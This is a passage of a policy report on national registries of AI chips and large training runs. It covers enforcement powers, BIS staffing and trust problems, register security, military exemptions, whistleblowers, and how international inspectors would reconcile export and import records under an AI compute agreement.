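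Kazakhstan's law on digital assets took effect in April 2023. It requires miners to hold a licence and provides for registration of their machines, which makes it a closer precedent for a chip registry. There is no equally clear compliance figure. In March 2022, before the law, Kazakhstan's financial monitoring agency reported that 106 illegal mining operations had shut down, about half of them voluntarily, and that officials had seized some 67,000 pieces of equipment. A crackdown can evidently uncover many machines, but these figures do not show how many remained hidden.

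AI chips should be easier to register than mining machines because a few large companies own most AI chips. A cloud company with public accounts has far more to lose from an illegal data centre than a miner with ten machines in a garage. But Russia's experience suggests that a legal duty to register may not produce a complete initial inventory within months, especially among small owners.

### The records compared

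In the table, "partly" means the record covers only some chips or companies, or gives only totals. None of these regimes gives an international inspector the right to examine its records.

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Chip identity | Owner | Location | Training runs | Use | Who holds the data | Official checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | No | Yes, large clusters | Yes, large clusters | Yes, above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Commerce Department | Possible under the Defense Production Act |
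| US H200 licences, in force | Model and quantity | Buyer | Partly | No | Intended remote users | BIS | Yes, but difficult in China |
| US remote-access rule, in force | Partly | Partly | Partly | No general record | Partly | BIS and exporters | BIS end-use checks |
| US Chip Security Act as introduced, not yet law | Yes, exported products | Department may verify | Yes | No | Current end-user | Commerce Department | Yes |
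| California SB 53, in force | No | Developer only | No | Partly, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Partly | Developers and the state | No routine site inspection |
| New York RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | No | Developer only | No | No run-by-run record | Partly | Developers and the state | No routine chip inspection |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | No | Developer only | No | No run-by-run record | Partly | Developers and auditors | Independent audits |
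| EU AI Act, in force | No | Model provider | No | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Intended tasks | Providers and the Commission | Commission can evaluate models |
| EU data-centre reporting, in force | No | Yes | Yes | No | Energy and capacity | Member states and the Commission | Depends on the member state |
| China's algorithm and AI service filings, in force | No | Service provider | No | No | Public service | Cyberspace Administration | Yes, of providers |
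| China's computing-power plan, under way | Identifiers for resources | Partly | Partly | No | Available capacity | Connected platforms and authorities | Not its purpose |
| Malaysia's permits, in force | Type and quantity | Parties to the shipment | Destination | No | Declared end use | Trade ministry | Yes, of shipments |
| Singapore's and Taiwan's permits, in force | Type and quantity, listed goods | Parties to the shipment | Destination | No | Declared end use | Trade or customs authorities | Yes, of shipments |
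| Russia's mining registers | Partly | Yes, registered miners | Partly | Not applicable | Mining | Tax Service and other authorities | Yes, by national authorities |
| Kazakhstan's mining register | Yes, registered machines | Yes | Partly | Not applicable | Mining | Digital ministry | Yes, by national authorities |

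## The national authority: powers, staff, secrecy and independence

Trade ministries, AI regulators, energy offices and private exporters each hold some of the information the two registers would contain, but no one is responsible for combining it. A state that wanted to declare all its chips and large training runs would need a national authority to combine this information, with the legal power to check whether owners' reports are true.

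### Legal powers

| Power | Why the registers need it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Compel reports | Chip sellers, owners, holders and developers have to file entries by a deadline | The registers list only volunteers |
| Enter sites without warning | Inspectors have to compare entries with the racks | Owners bring chips back before a visit, or refuse one |
| Demand cloud providers' records | Only the provider knows which customer used which chips | A developer trains on rented chips and reports nothing |
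| Reach foreign owners | Chips in the country may belong to a company abroad | The operator blames the owner, who ignores the letter |
| Penalise false entries | An honest entry has to be cheaper than a false one | Owners treat small fines as a business cost |
| Stop a transfer or a run | Some violations take only days | The authority can only record the violation |

When BIS checks what became of an American export, it rates the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" covers checks the officer could not finish, for instance because the buyer refused to cooperate, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS needs cooperation because it is working in other countries. It checked a site of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider, together with Singapore's authorities,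 according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A national authority inspecting sites in its own country could get a warrant, and the law could make refusal an offence.

Rules are harder to enforce against foreign owners, because a court in Malaysia cannot easily fine a company in Delaware. The authority could instead make the operator of each building responsible for every chip in it. If an owner withheld its part of a registry entry, the operator would have to switch off that owner's chips covered by the entry.

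Fines have to be very large to deter cheating. If a company expects a forbidden run to earn it $500 million and thinks inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of catching it, a fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion to remove the expected profit. The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. Criminal liability for the executive who signs the registry entry would probably be a stronger deterrent.

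The law also has to allow for violations that are discovered late. BIS's head of enforcement has asked Congress to extend the time limit for prosecuting export violations from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. A false opening inventory could go unnoticed for more than ten years, so the time limit for prosecuting one should run from the date of discovery.

The authority has to be able to stop a training run within hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days, so a court hearing the following week would come too late. The authority could order a pause at once and defend it before a judge within a set period, such as 72 hours. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, the pause costs $480,000 a day, and the developer can resume from its last checkpoint. Reversing a completed run is much harder. Barnett argues that a state might be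 unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy of the model.

### Who could keep the registers

Governments could give the registers to an existing agency, a new regulator or somebody outside government. The main options compare roughly as follows:

| Keeper | Access | Trust | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control agency | Good for exports, poor for chips that stay at home | Depends on the ministry above it | Existing staff, but shifting priorities |
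| New AI regulator | As wide as its statute | Can be separate from trade and industry policy | Slow to build, then fairly durable |
| Chipmakers | Excellent for first sales, poor after resale | Weak, since they would check their own customers | Depends on commercial interest |
| Non-profit | No power to compel | Possibly acceptable to rival states | Depends on fees or donors |
| Body shared by small states | Each member has to grant entry | Members can check one another | Survives a change of government, but members can leave |

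BIS is the best-documented export-control agency. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025. The White House requested $313 million for fiscal 2026 according to CNAS, but $303 million according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The lower figure fits the 59 per cent increase reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee, so BIS received less than half of the increase it wanted.

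BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but no long-term workforce plan, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. More recent figures cover only part of the staff. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News, puts the number of special agents below 200, with about a dozen abroad. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, had left in 18 months.

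The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Those checks covered all kinds of controlled goods. Looking for 10,000 missing chips twice a year in a registry of 20.2 million would take about 9,300 inspections, about five times as many as BIS completed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BIS, because an inspector in a large data centre could check many chips in a day, while BIS officers often travel to see a single shipment.

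The Inspector General's audit raises more doubt about BIS's follow-up than about its numbers. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after shipment, roughly one in 14,600. The auditors found 99 of these checks still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had not put the buyer on its watch list despite an unsatisfactory result. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the software cannot flag overdue checks and supervisors must open each record by hand. A register with millions of entries would need automatic warnings about overdue checks from the start.

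BIS has asked for much more money for fiscal 2027, requesting $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The money would pay for 290 more agents and 38 engineers, and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. But the request includes 40 analysts for tariff investigations, which BIS also runs. RedState reports that the Commerce Department assigned BIS agents, typically three or four at a time, to guard the Commerce Secretary. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against him. A register needs staff whom ministers cannot easily move to other work.

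Trust is a harder problem for BIS than staffing. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes unnamed officials who allege that the Commerce Department blocked dozens of investigations and that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the allegations of interference "completely false". BIS can also point to about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The department's inspector general opened a review of BIS's oversight of advanced chips in November 2026. Even if the review clears BIS, other governments will have seen how easily such a dispute can arise.

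A chipmaker running the registry would start with better information, since it assigns the serial numbers and knows the first buyers. But it may lose track of chips that other companies resell. According to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*, the 50,000 Megaspeed chips missing from Nvidia's inventory had apparently come through hardware partners. Nvidia had already told the US government that its inspections had found the hardware where it should be. It later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but would not disclose how many chips it found. Chipmakers should therefore be legally required to supply data to the registry, but should not run it.

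A non-profit might suit governments that distrust each other's agencies. One proposal is for an international body called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells). Buyer and seller would both confirm each transfer, and most of the register would be public. Chipmakers would pay a deposit of perhaps 5 per cent of a chip's price, which OHGOOD would return to the current owner in five annual instalments. If nobody claimed an instalment, OHGOOD would know the chip's entry might be out of date.

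Each instalment on a $40,000 chip would be $400, which is enough to make a careless company file its forms. But an owner who hid 10,000 chips would give up only $4 million a year on hardware worth $400 million, and could avoid that loss by still claiming the money from a false address. OHGOOD could not enter the building to check. Its design leaves investigation and prosecution to national regulators, so it could only supplement national authorities.

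Small states could share an authority, as Argentina and Brazil do for nuclear material. They could then share a database, a laboratory and the few engineers who can tell a real server from a replica, but they would not save much on inspections. If five states had 20,000 chips each, each state would need 45 random checks for a 90 per cent chance of noticing 1,000 missing chips, or 225 checks in all. A joint authority would need 229 checks for the same chance of noticing 1,000 missing chips among the combined 100,000.

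For a country with many chips, a new regulator with its own statute looks like the best body to keep the registers, because its powers could cover domestic chips and training runs as well as exports. Building it would take several years, so an existing agency could start the registers and later hand over its staff and database to the regulator.

### Separating the regulator from the promoters

Governments have made the mistake of having one agency both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until 1975, when Congress split it up after critics argued that it neglected safety regulation.

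BIS has a similar mix of duties, because it helps to arrange chip sales that its officers must later police. Its annual report lists among its achievements the agreements that let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia invest in advanced American chips.

*Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Hindustan Times article carrying Bloomberg's reporting, describes how informal contact can affect such an agency. Nvidia's general counsel called the head of BIS in 2025 to ask about the Megaspeed investigation. In the following weeks, BIS told its staff to route requests to Nvidia through the head of the bureau or get his approval. It is unclear whether the lawyer asked for anything specific, and BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement.

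An AI authority could prevent some of these doubts by publishing a log of its contacts with companies and recording why it closed each case. Its head should serve a fixed term, and ministers should have no power to direct individual investigations. A levy on registered chips could protect its budget. At CNAS's figure of $300,000 per employee, a staff of 200 would cost $60 million a year, or $6 per chip in a country with ten million registered chips.

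### Protecting the register itself

A complete chip registry would be valuable to thieves, spies and military planners. Governments have lost comparable records before. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen data from background investigations of about 21.5 million people.

The authority can limit the damage from a leak by giving each user only what the job requires:

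| User | Access |
|---|---|
| Public | National totals, number of inspections, errors found |
| Owner or developer | Its own entries |
| Analyst | Chip counts and balances, with code numbers in place of names and addresses |
| Inspector | The full entry for a site, for the period of the visit |
| Two senior officials acting together | The list that links code numbers to names and addresses |

OHGOOD's designers prefer a public register, pointing out that the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. Researchers have also mapped many large data centres. But a public list of exact chip numbers and owners would help an attacker choose targets and give firms another reason to omit information.

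The authority should encrypt the database entries and keep the keys on separate machines. It should also log every search, with the user's name and reason, and immediately send a copy of the log entry to an outside auditor, so that an administrator cannot erase the evidence. If an inspector who normally opens 20 entries a day requests 20,000, the system should refuse the request and alert someone.

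The authority could rewrite its own records even if they were encrypted. To make changes detectable, it could calculate a hash of each entry, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remained. It would publish only that final hash. For a register of a million entries, 20 intermediate hashes would be enough to prove that a particular entry was there on the day of publication, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and the other entries could stay secret. Each entry would need a random number mixed in before hashing, or outsiders could guess its contents and test the guess. The method exposes later changes but not entries that were missing from the start.

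Firms could keep their model weights, training data, code and prices on their own premises, and give the authority hashes of anything a later check might need. They would have to tell it the number, identity, holder and location of their chips, and the dates and size of a training run. The Inspector General's audit of BIS is a useful model for publishing results. The public version blacks out the types of goods involved but shows how many checks BIS missed and what the goods were worth.

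### Military and classified sites

Barnett warns that governments may exclude military data centres. The first problem this raises is domestic, because a civilian authority may have no right to enter such sites or even to know where they are. If so, it cannot honestly certify that a declaration is complete.

Suppose a country has received a million chips and civilian owners account for 900,000. If the armed forces report holding 95,000, the authority has 5,000 left to find. If they report nothing, it has 100,000 left to find, which could easily include a smuggler's stockpile. Even if the military total is kept secret, anyone who knows the other two figures can estimate it by subtraction.

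The armed forces could keep a separate classified register in the same format as the main register, which would receive only the total. A few of the authority's staff with security clearance could audit the classified register. They should report to a parliamentary committee or a judge rather than to the defence minister, who is in charge of the sites under audit.

Training runs are more sensitive than chip counts. Barnett expects states that bar inspectors from their military data centres to bar them from their classified AI research programmes too. An auditor with a security clearance could confirm that a run stayed below the limit without revealing its purpose. Without at least this check, a military exemption would cover the runs that rival states worry about most.

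### When the state is the violator

Most whistleblower schemes rely on the state wanting the information. A US Senate committee has urged BIS to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). CNAS also proposes letting private individuals sue violators and keep part of the penalty, so a case could begin even if BIS had ignored the violation.

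Neither measure would do much for an engineer who discovers that her own government is training a forbidden model, because reporting it may be a crime. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, spent 18 years in prison for describing Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israel, however, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had not broken it.

An agreement could require each member to exempt such reports from its secrecy laws if they go to a named recipient, such as a cleared judge or the international body. A government set on cheating might ignore its own exemption, so other members could also promise asylum to people who make the reports.

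If 200 people know the secret and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. Better whistleblower protection that doubled each person's chance of reporting would raise these figures to 98 and 33 per cent. The real figures would be lower because a government would choose loyal staff, so the authority should treat whistleblowers as a useful extra.

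### Power over computing

The registers would also give a government new power over its own citizens. Officials who knew who held every large cluster, and had the power to stop a training run, could obstruct a hostile newspaper, a critical university or a competitor of a favoured company. Cloud records could show them what customers were working on.

Supporters reply that high thresholds would leave nearly everyone out. A cluster of 1,000 H100s costs about $32 million, so a threshold of that size would exclude hobbyists and most small firms. But the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, an authority that began at 1,000 H100s would have to lower its threshold to 16 in just under four years to keep the same coverage. At sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, it would have to do so in about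 one year.

The law can also exclude users' prompts and the names of small customers from the registers, and forbid the police or tax office to search the records. These limits protect people reasonably well as long as the registers account for how the chips were used. If some chips' use is unexplained, the authority will want to know exactly what they were doing. A later parliament could also relax the rules.

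Judicial review protects companies with good lawyers better than it protects people who never learn that officials looked at their records. It is also weaker when the evidence is secret. The American court that reviews intelligence surveillance usually hears only the government's side, and for decades it approved more than 99 per cent of applications, some of them after changes. In registry cases, an independent lawyer with security clearance could argue the owner's side.

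With these safeguards, the chip registry is fairly easy to defend, because it records valuable equipment that few companies own. Detailed records of how the chips are used are harder to defend, so the law should require more evidence before the authority can inspect a customer's work than before it can count chips. The law should also allow only a court to extend a pause beyond the first few days.

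### From a first register to full reliance

The grades below are this report's own synthesis. The times are rough judgements for a state with a working civil service and a few large chip owners.

1. Within a year, a state could order chip sellers and anyone with more than about 1,000 H100-equivalents to report their chips and large training runs. It would need a short law, a secure database with a query log, and perhaps 30 staff. The government would learn who held most of its computing capacity, but other states would have only its word.
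2. In about two years, it could add surprise inspections, serial numbers from chipmakers, a yearly chip balance for each site, and penalties for false entries. Its chip entries would then be reasonably trustworthy, though it might still be missing whole sites.
3. In two to four years, it could lower the threshold to match the agreement's training limit, obtain cloud records, compare declared runs with available chip time, and order a pause within hours.
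4. In three to five years, it could have an independent regulator with its own funding, cleared auditors in military data centres, and a safe route for whistleblowers. The legal work should begin in the first year, because a ministry that already controls the registers may be reluctant to give them up.
5. Full reliance would take several consecutive years of balanced accounts, outside evidence that no large site was missing, and access for foreign inspectors to repeat a sample of the checks, including at military sites. It would also take a training transcript that a state could not forge, which researchers do not yet know how to produce.

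## How international inspectors would use national records, and whether they could do without them

A government's rivals put little trust in its own records, however good the authority that keeps them, so international inspectors would have to compare those records with evidence from elsewhere. The easiest evidence to get is often another country's records, because most countries import their AI chips, and each import is also an export from somewhere else.

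### A shipment of 50,000 chips

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, belong to an agreement limiting training runs. Country A reports that its companies shipped 50,000 AI chips to Country B during the year, but Country B's registry lists only 46,000 arrivals from Country A.

The procedure starts when each government sends the international body a declaration of its opening inventory, the year's changes and its closing inventory, listed by site and serial number. Country A also lists every chip it exported, with the buyer and the shipping date. The body needs the serial numbers because totals can hide errors that cancel out. If 500 of Country B's entries did not appear on Country A's list, 4,500 chips would be missing and 500 would be of unknown origin, but the totals would still differ by 4,000. Here all 46,000 entries match, so the body knows which 4,000 chips to ask about.

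It does not yet know which country is wrong. An exporter in Country A may have written "Country B" on the customs form and sent the chips somewhere else. A dealer in Country B may have kept them off the books, or the government itself may have taken them. The body therefore questions both countries and gives them 30 days to reply. Most of the gap turns out to have an ordinary cause:

| Explanation | Chips | Evidence from outside Country B |
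|---|---:|---|
| Still in transit when Country B closed its books | 1,800 | The shipping company's records |
| Resold to Country C | 900 | Country C's registry |
| Bought by owners too small to have to register | 300 | The exporter's invoices |
| Unexplained | 1,000 | None |

If the 1,000 unexplained chips are H100s running at half speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, before the 30-day deadline for replies. Under a low limit on training compute, the body would have to match each shipment within days of its arrival instead of waiting for annual reports.

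The body should then send inspectors to the last known holders of the missing chips, and also to some sites picked at random so that Country B cannot predict where they will go. It can save effort by rechecking a sample of the national authority's own inspections. Suppose that authority reports checking 500 chips and finding all of them in place, when 50 were missing. International inspectors who promptly rechecked 22 of the 500 would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false results. They would also have to check chips that the national authority had not examined, because Country B could take particular care to keep the 500 in place.

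At each site, the inspectors compare the chips with Country B's registry and with the list of 1,000 missing serial numbers. They find 600 of the missing chips, still in their boxes, in a university storeroom. The university had thought it only had to register chips once it switched them on. The other 400 went to a distributor that has since closed, and nobody can say where they are.

The body can now conclude that 49,600 of the 50,000 chips are accounted for. The other 400 are a serious problem if the agreement's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which they could reach in about 59 days, but a negligible one if the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take them about 160 years. In either case, the body should send their serial numbers to every member's registry.

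The agreement should specify in advance what happens when a discrepancy remains, or every case will become a diplomatic dispute. For instance, it might reduce Country B's import allowance by 400 chips until someone finds the missing chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusing to answer or to admit inspectors as a violation in itself.

### When the record-keeper is the suspect

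In the case so far, Country B has been trying to help. If its government had taken the chips for a secret project, its national authority could still have appeared to cooperate while supplying forged papers. The central difficulty with relying on national records is that the government keeping them may have something to hide.

Records that are easy to fake are a problem for honest governments too, because they do little to reassure other countries. Suppose Country A's analysts see a 10 per cent chance that Country B is cheating, and Country B then hands over a complete and tidy set of records. If a cheating government could produce equally convincing records 95 per cent of the time, the analysts should lower their estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. If they instead had an inspection that would expose a cheating government 80 per cent of the time, and it found nothing, their estimate should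 fall to about 2 per cent, assuming that an honest country always passes.

An honest government gains most from tests that it would probably fail if it were lying. For example, it can let inspectors choose the sites and bring their own equipment. It can also ask foreign chipmakers to send serial numbers directly to the international body, so that its own officials never handle them.

Barnett stresses that a state which honestly tracks all its chips still has to convince its rivals that it does. Similarly, a state with no secret research programmes has to show that it has none. As a last resort, he suggests, states could switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would be tolerable for one disputed data hall, but a country that did it with all its chips would lose all the income from them.

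Matching records also fails if exporter and importer collude. If Countries A and B were allies and both left a shipment of 10,000 chips out of their declarations, their records would still agree. To detect the omission, inspectors would need figures from a third party, such as the factory that made the chips or the company that supplied their memory.

### Starting early with an incomplete system

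Researchers disagree about how much an agreement should depend on national records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that an agreement should start modestly, based on the history of nuclear non-proliferation treaties, arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow, and nuclear test bans.

Baker found that all the strongest verification systems had grown out of weaker ones. International inspectors at first covered only research reactors, and later all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. He concludes that governments should build an initial, incomplete system for AI, with legal powers that would let them close the gaps quickly once they had the will.

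He reasons that the three main obstacles to an AI agreement are secrecy, cost and the lack of any precedent. States have already accepted comparable intrusions on their secrets from nuclear inspections. By his rough calculation, inspecting the chips in data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. A small working system would set a precedent and let companies find out whether inspectors leak their secrets while little is at stake.

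Barnett also argues that timing matters, because he considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, and thinks that the wide spread of AI hardware may be effectively impossible to reverse once it has happened. Starting a registry too early wastes some money on paperwork, but a government that starts too late may never find the chips.

According to Baker, the strongest nuclear verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, although cheats tested these systems only a few times at most. Their weaker predecessors did fail, and inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites. None of the secret programmes they missed had produced a weapon by the time it was discovered or abandoned, so governments had time to learn from their mistakes.

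Inspectors would have much less time with AI than with nuclear weapons, since a bomb programme takes years and a forbidden training run may take weeks. This is no reason to delay starting the registries. But governments would be unwise to accept a strict limit on their own AI development while a new and incomplete registry was the only proof of a rival's compliance.

### Designing for a state that lies

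Baker and colleagues start from a pessimistic assumption, that a state is determined to conceal what it is doing. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips, which could log traces of what each chip has done;
- devices on the cables between chips, which copy the data that passes through;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters;
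- protection and rewards for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

In their view, a full version of any one of the six layers could verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

The cable devices, called network taps, show how such a layer could work without trust. Before installation, engineers from both sides would check that the tap did not leak secrets to one side or give false readings to the other. The operator would declare what its cluster was doing, and a separate, secured computer would compare that declaration with the data the tap copied. Inspectors would learn only whether the two matched. Some versions could be fitted to chips already in use.

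Nobody has yet solved the most important technical problem, which is how to confirm from the copied data that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the built-in features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. Methods that rely on people are available sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

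Even this design still needs declarations. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that declared uses of computing power are permitted and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The first part requires declarations to check. For the second, taps and meters can account for data centres that inspectors know about, but inspectors must first find out where those data centres are. With the technical layers, inspectors would no longer have to trust an operator's account of what its chips did, but they would still need a list of the chips from another source.

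### Gathering the chips into a few places

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues reduces the problem by controlling where chips are kept. According to Barnett's summary, states would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, and monitors at the factories would make sure new chips went only there.

Under this rule, a large cluster anywhere else would be a violation whatever it was computing. An inspector who found 1,000 unlisted chips in a warehouse would not need to know whether they had been used to train a model or forecast the weather.

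Inspectors could also stay at the sites permanently. Placing four resident inspectors at each of the world's data centres above 10 megawatts (up to 1,325 in 2023) would take as many as 5,300 people. If states gathered their AI chips into 100 sites, ten inspectors at each would take only 1,000. Barnett notes that most AI computing capacity is already in relatively few large data centres, so states may not have to move much of it.

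But officials cannot consolidate chips they do not know about, so the draft treaty still starts with a national register of clusters. Checks would depend almost entirely on a state's records for the first few months, and much less after the chips were consolidated. Companies would also have to give up control over where they build, which is a lot to ask for an agreement that might collapse.

### Missiles and chips

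Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union worked without a civilian regulator. Under the early treaties, each side counted the other's missiles from space. Later treaties required each side to report the number, type and location of all its treaty-limited weapons. The other side checked these reports with satellites, on-site inspections and radar that tracked test flights, according to Baker. The inspections mostly involved simple measurements.

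The last of these treaties, New START, gave each missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Under an earlier treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, while Americans did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk. Arms inspectors have therefore already used serial numbers, random visits and factory monitoring. But these methods worked only while both governments consented. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

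Neither side needed a registry law, because each side's armed forces owned the missiles and already knew where they were. An American president could get the information for a declaration from the Pentagon. If China asked today how many AI chips there are in Ohio, no American official could look up the answer. The companies that own the chips know, but no law requires them to tell the government.

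The two cases also differ in scale. New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while a single data centre may hold 100,000 chips. Unlike missiles, chips can pass through distributors in Singapore and be rented out by the hour.

Private ownership also changes who bears the burden of inspection. A private company, Hercules, ran the plant in Utah, but its customer for missile motors was the government. An AI company would open its data centre to officials from a country whose firms compete with it, while the benefit went mainly to the public. It would have good reason to sue, so its government would need a law that could withstand a court challenge.

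The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent than missile treaties in this respect. Baker counts it as one of only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War to have had verification requirements. Both the United States and China belong to it. Each member must set up a national authority, and private chemical plants declare what they make and admit international inspectors. In the United States, BIS collects the industry's declarations. American law lets officials obtain a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry, but it also lets the president block an inspection on national security grounds. If an AI agreement allowed such an exception, governments would probably use it to block inspections of the data centres their rivals most wanted to see.

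### In what sense registries are a precondition

Verification does not strictly require national registries. Countries could rely on satellites and spies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at first. An international body could in principle send its own staff to count every chip. If an agreement prohibited only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, intelligence agencies might find every cluster large enough for such a run without the inspected country's help.

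The stronger claim is that inspectors cannot get a complete picture at a tolerable cost without a chip registry. This seems right for agreements with low limits, because a registry replaces most of the searching with accounting. In the case of Countries A and B, inspectors with the records had to look for only 1,000 chips, and they knew the serial numbers. Without Country B's registry, they would have had to search for all 50,000 in a country where any large building might hold some.

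National registries reduce the number of inspections most when production records are good. Suppose Country B has 800 buildings that could hold a secret hall. If one did, inspectors who picked buildings at random would have to visit 720 of them for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. But if the factories' records and Country B's registry accounted for every chip that had entered the country, inspectors could be fairly confident that there was no such hall and visit only a few buildings. Satellite searches and tips from informants would still be useful as a check on the records, but not as a substitute for them.

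The case for a national register of training runs is weaker than the case for a register of chips. Inspectors need operators to explain what their chips have been doing, but operators could give that explanation directly to inspectors, under seal, without sending a copy to the national authority. Some companies might prefer this, since their own government would learn less. A national register is still helpful because it gives the state early notice and lets it correct mistakes before international inspectors arrive. An agreement could probably work without one if inspectors had good access to the chips and their power meters.

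A national authority is harder to replace, because somebody has to obtain warrants, compel companies to answer and penalise false entries, and few states would give those powers to a foreign body. An agreement could require each member to create one after signing, although a late start would make the opening inventory harder.

### The danger of a tidy register

A well-kept register can make inspectors too confident. Iraq's declarations to the IAEA were almost entirely correct while it ran a large secret nuclear programme. A government that planned to cheat with AI chips would have good reason to do the same and keep accurate records of everything except its secret data centre.

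Rules that reward good record-keeping with fewer inspections would make it easier to hide a secret hall. Suppose that inspectors visit 30 sites a year in a country with poor records and 10 in a country with excellent ones. If each visit had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing a secret hall, for example because an employee spoke up, keeping excellent records would cut a country's yearly risk of exposure from 79 per cent to 40 per cent.

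An agreement can limit this danger by reserving part of the inspectors' time for places outside the register, even when the accounts are good. The international body should also report separately on whether the declared chips are where they should be and on how hard it has looked for undeclared ones, because a prime minister who reads only that "all declared chips are accounted for" may take it to mean all chips.

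Inspectors could also test themselves. Baker and colleagues want experts to attack proposed verification methods before anyone relies on them. For example, a cooperating government could hide 500 chips, telling only a few senior officials at the international body, and see how long the inspectors took to find them. If the inspectors failed, member states would know that a clean report was weak evidence that no chips were hidden.

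### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has publicly offered to exchange chip records with a rival. Such an offer is most likely to come in the talks between the United States and China, which have moved quickly compared with the past few years. The two countries agreed in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The White House says President Trump and President Xi agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November.

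The White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the US-China channel for AI incidents or what information each side would give the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) lists safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel, but not chip records, as the subjects for Bessent's meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng.

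Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's summary of the meeting mentioned AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not explain what they would consist of, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

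Guardrails could eventually include limits that need verification, but Trump's other remarks that week make this seem less likely. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Any formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so at least 11 Republicans would have to join them if every senator voted.

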